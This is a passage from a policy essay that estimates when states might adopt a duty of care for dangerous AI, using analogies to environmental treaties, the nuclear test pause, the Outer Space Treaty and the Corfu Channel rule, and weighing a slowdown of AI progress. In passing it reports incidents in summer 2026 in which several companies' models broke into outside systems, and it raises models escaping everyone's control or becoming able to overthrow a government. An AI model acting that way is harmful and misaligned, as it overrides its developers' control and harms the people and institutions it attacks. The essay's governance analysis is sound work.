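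Comparing these dates with the environmental timetable depends on which environmental event the 2023 Bletchley summit matches. If it matches the Stockholm conference, states have already adopted the norm, and the duty becomes universal 20 years later, in 2043. If it matches the publication of *Silent Spring*, states adopt the norm in 2033 and the duty becomes universal in 2053. A pessimist could compare the summit to the failed Bern conference of 1913. The last two columns convert the forecast years into environmental ones. For example, if Bletchley matches *Silent Spring*, 2030 corresponds to 1969, because each is seven years after the matched event.

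| Bletchley as AI's version of | Norm adopted | Norm universal | 2030 corresponds to | 2040 corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern, 1913 | 2082 | 2102 | 1920 | 1930 |
| *Silent Spring*, 1962 | 2033 | 2053 | 1969 | 1979 |
| Stockholm, 1972 | 2023 | 2043 | 1979 | 1989 |

Stockholm is the least convincing match for Bletchley, because governments at Bletchley declared no duty of their own. *Silent Spring* fits better, though the comparison slightly overstates Bletchley's importance, since the book helped start a mass movement and no AI summit has. AI's equivalent of the *Torrey Canyon* spill could also be the incidents in the summer of 2026, when several companies' models broke into outside systems. Stockholm followed the oil spill by five years, so this comparison puts adoption in 2031 and universality in 2051, close to the *Silent Spring* dates.

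On the *Silent Spring* reading, whether the norm comes in time depends on which forecast is right. If Patel is right, AI matches the best experts three years before states declare a duty. The equivalent point for the environment is 1969, when Sweden had an environmental agency but the Stockholm conference was still three years away. If Erdil's median is right, AI reaches that level seven years after the declaration. States would then be about where environmental diplomacy was in 1979, when states signed the first convention on long-range air pollution, and still 13 years short of universality.

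The duty isn't universal by 2040 on any of these readings. That might be tolerable while only two countries host frontier developers, but it becomes much less tolerable as a given capability becomes cheaper to use. A median forecast is also a poor deadline, because the event has a 50 per cent chance of happening sooner. If full automation and AI better than every expert count as roughly the same event, Erdil's figures give a norm adopted in 2033 between a 20 and a 50 per cent chance of being late.

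If governments were still in charge, they could adopt a norm after any of these years, even once AI had passed human experts. But they would be bargaining with companies or rivals that had far more to lose from restraint, and perhaps far more power to refuse it.

### Ways to move faster

A shock could shorten the timetable. It seems to speed up the last step towards an agreement when people have already prepared a text. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had written a convention on warning their neighbours of nuclear accidents. In both cases diplomats had done much of the work beforehand. Test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting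 accidents in 1985, the year before the Chernobyl accident.

It doesn't always do even that. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they did so without the United States. They left the hardest question, how to share pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to an annex. In his interview with E-International Relations, Falkner saw two possibilities if the climate worsens quickly. States might recognise a common danger and act together, or they might compete harder for what is left. An AI disaster could also lead states either to cooperate or to compete harder.

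States could also write a treaty before the deep norm exists, as they did for outer space. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, just over nine years after the first satellite, they accepted international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. They must authorise and keep supervising what those companies do there. A 1972 convention made the launching state liable for damage on the ground, even without fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

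This is close to technology stewardship for one technology, and it suggests a treaty can come first. But states accepted responsibility for private rockets when hardly any existed, so they gave up little. AI companies came before any such treaty and are already worth trillions of dollars. Rocket launches are also easy to see, whereas the Soviet Union could hide its violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, another early treaty.

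The quickest way to establish a new norm may be to build on norms that states already accept. Finnemore and Sikkink note that campaigners do better when they attach a new demand to an established one. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, applied the same idea to computer attacks, and the General Assembly endorsed their report by consensus.

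States must not knowingly let their territory be used to harm other states. Under that rule, a government that knew a developer on its territory had a model breaking into foreign hospitals would already be in an awkward position, and states wouldn't have to wait thirty years to say so. But because the rule covers only what a government knows about, it gives governments little reason to find out what their companies are building. The UN version is also voluntary. The rule fits harm that someone does to another state better than harm from a model that escapes everyone's control. States could borrow from it for the first few clauses of a duty of care for dangerous AI, but the part about testing dangerous models before anything goes wrong would be new.

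AI might speed up diplomacy. It can translate, compare drafts and work out what a proposal would cost each country. Computers have helped negotiators before. In the late 1970s, delegates to the Law of the Sea talks could not agree on what seabed miners should pay, and a computer model of mining costs built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped them settle the terms. Delegates on both sides trusted the model and learned from it that some of their own assumptions were wrong. The talks still took nine years, and the United States refused to sign the resulting treaty.

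Drafting rarely delays a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI had a finished text in 2024 but no ratifications eighteen months later. AI is also weakest at judgments that cannot be checked, such as an ambassador's guess about whether a rival's promise is sincere. Internalisation may be the hardest stage to speed up, since it depends on officials growing used to a norm over their careers. Meanwhile, the models that could help diplomats also speed up AI research, so diplomacy would have to become much faster just to keep up.

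### Slowing AI down

States could instead change the other calendar. Suppose that slowing AI progress to a fraction f of its present speed delays the forecast date in proportion. To have a norm in year N before AI reaches its forecast level in year F, counting from 2026, they would need

f = (F − 2026) / (N − 2026)

If Patel's forecast of 2030 is right and states adopt the norm in 2033, AI progress would have to slow to about 57 per cent of its present speed for the norm to be adopted in time. If the norm also had to be universal by then, and that took until 2053, progress would have to slow to about 15 per cent of its present speed. With Erdil's forecast of 2040, no slowing is needed for adoption, and slowing to roughly half the present speed would be enough for universality.

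Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has called for developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without any slowing, someone could have an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. OpenAI's proposal for moving limits on AI ability is a milder version of the same idea, and OpenAI would have to obey those limits itself.

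Two governments and a handful of companies could slow frontier AI out of fear, whereas a deep norm needs nearly every state to accept it. Agreeing to a slowdown to give a norm of restraint time to form is therefore not entirely circular, although states may need some shared norm of restraint to reach the agreement. Patel concludes from his debate that the United States should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a global treaty.

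The timing of a pause is a more awkward problem. One participant in that debate argued, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that began too early might use up its political support and end before most voters had noticed the danger. It would also become harder to maintain as the cost of developing AI fell and more developers could afford to build frontier systems.

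The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried a pause of this kind in late 1958, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and set off the largest nuclear explosion in history eight weeks later. The pause had lasted almost three years, but on the *Silent Spring* timetable, states are still seven years away from declaring a duty over AI.
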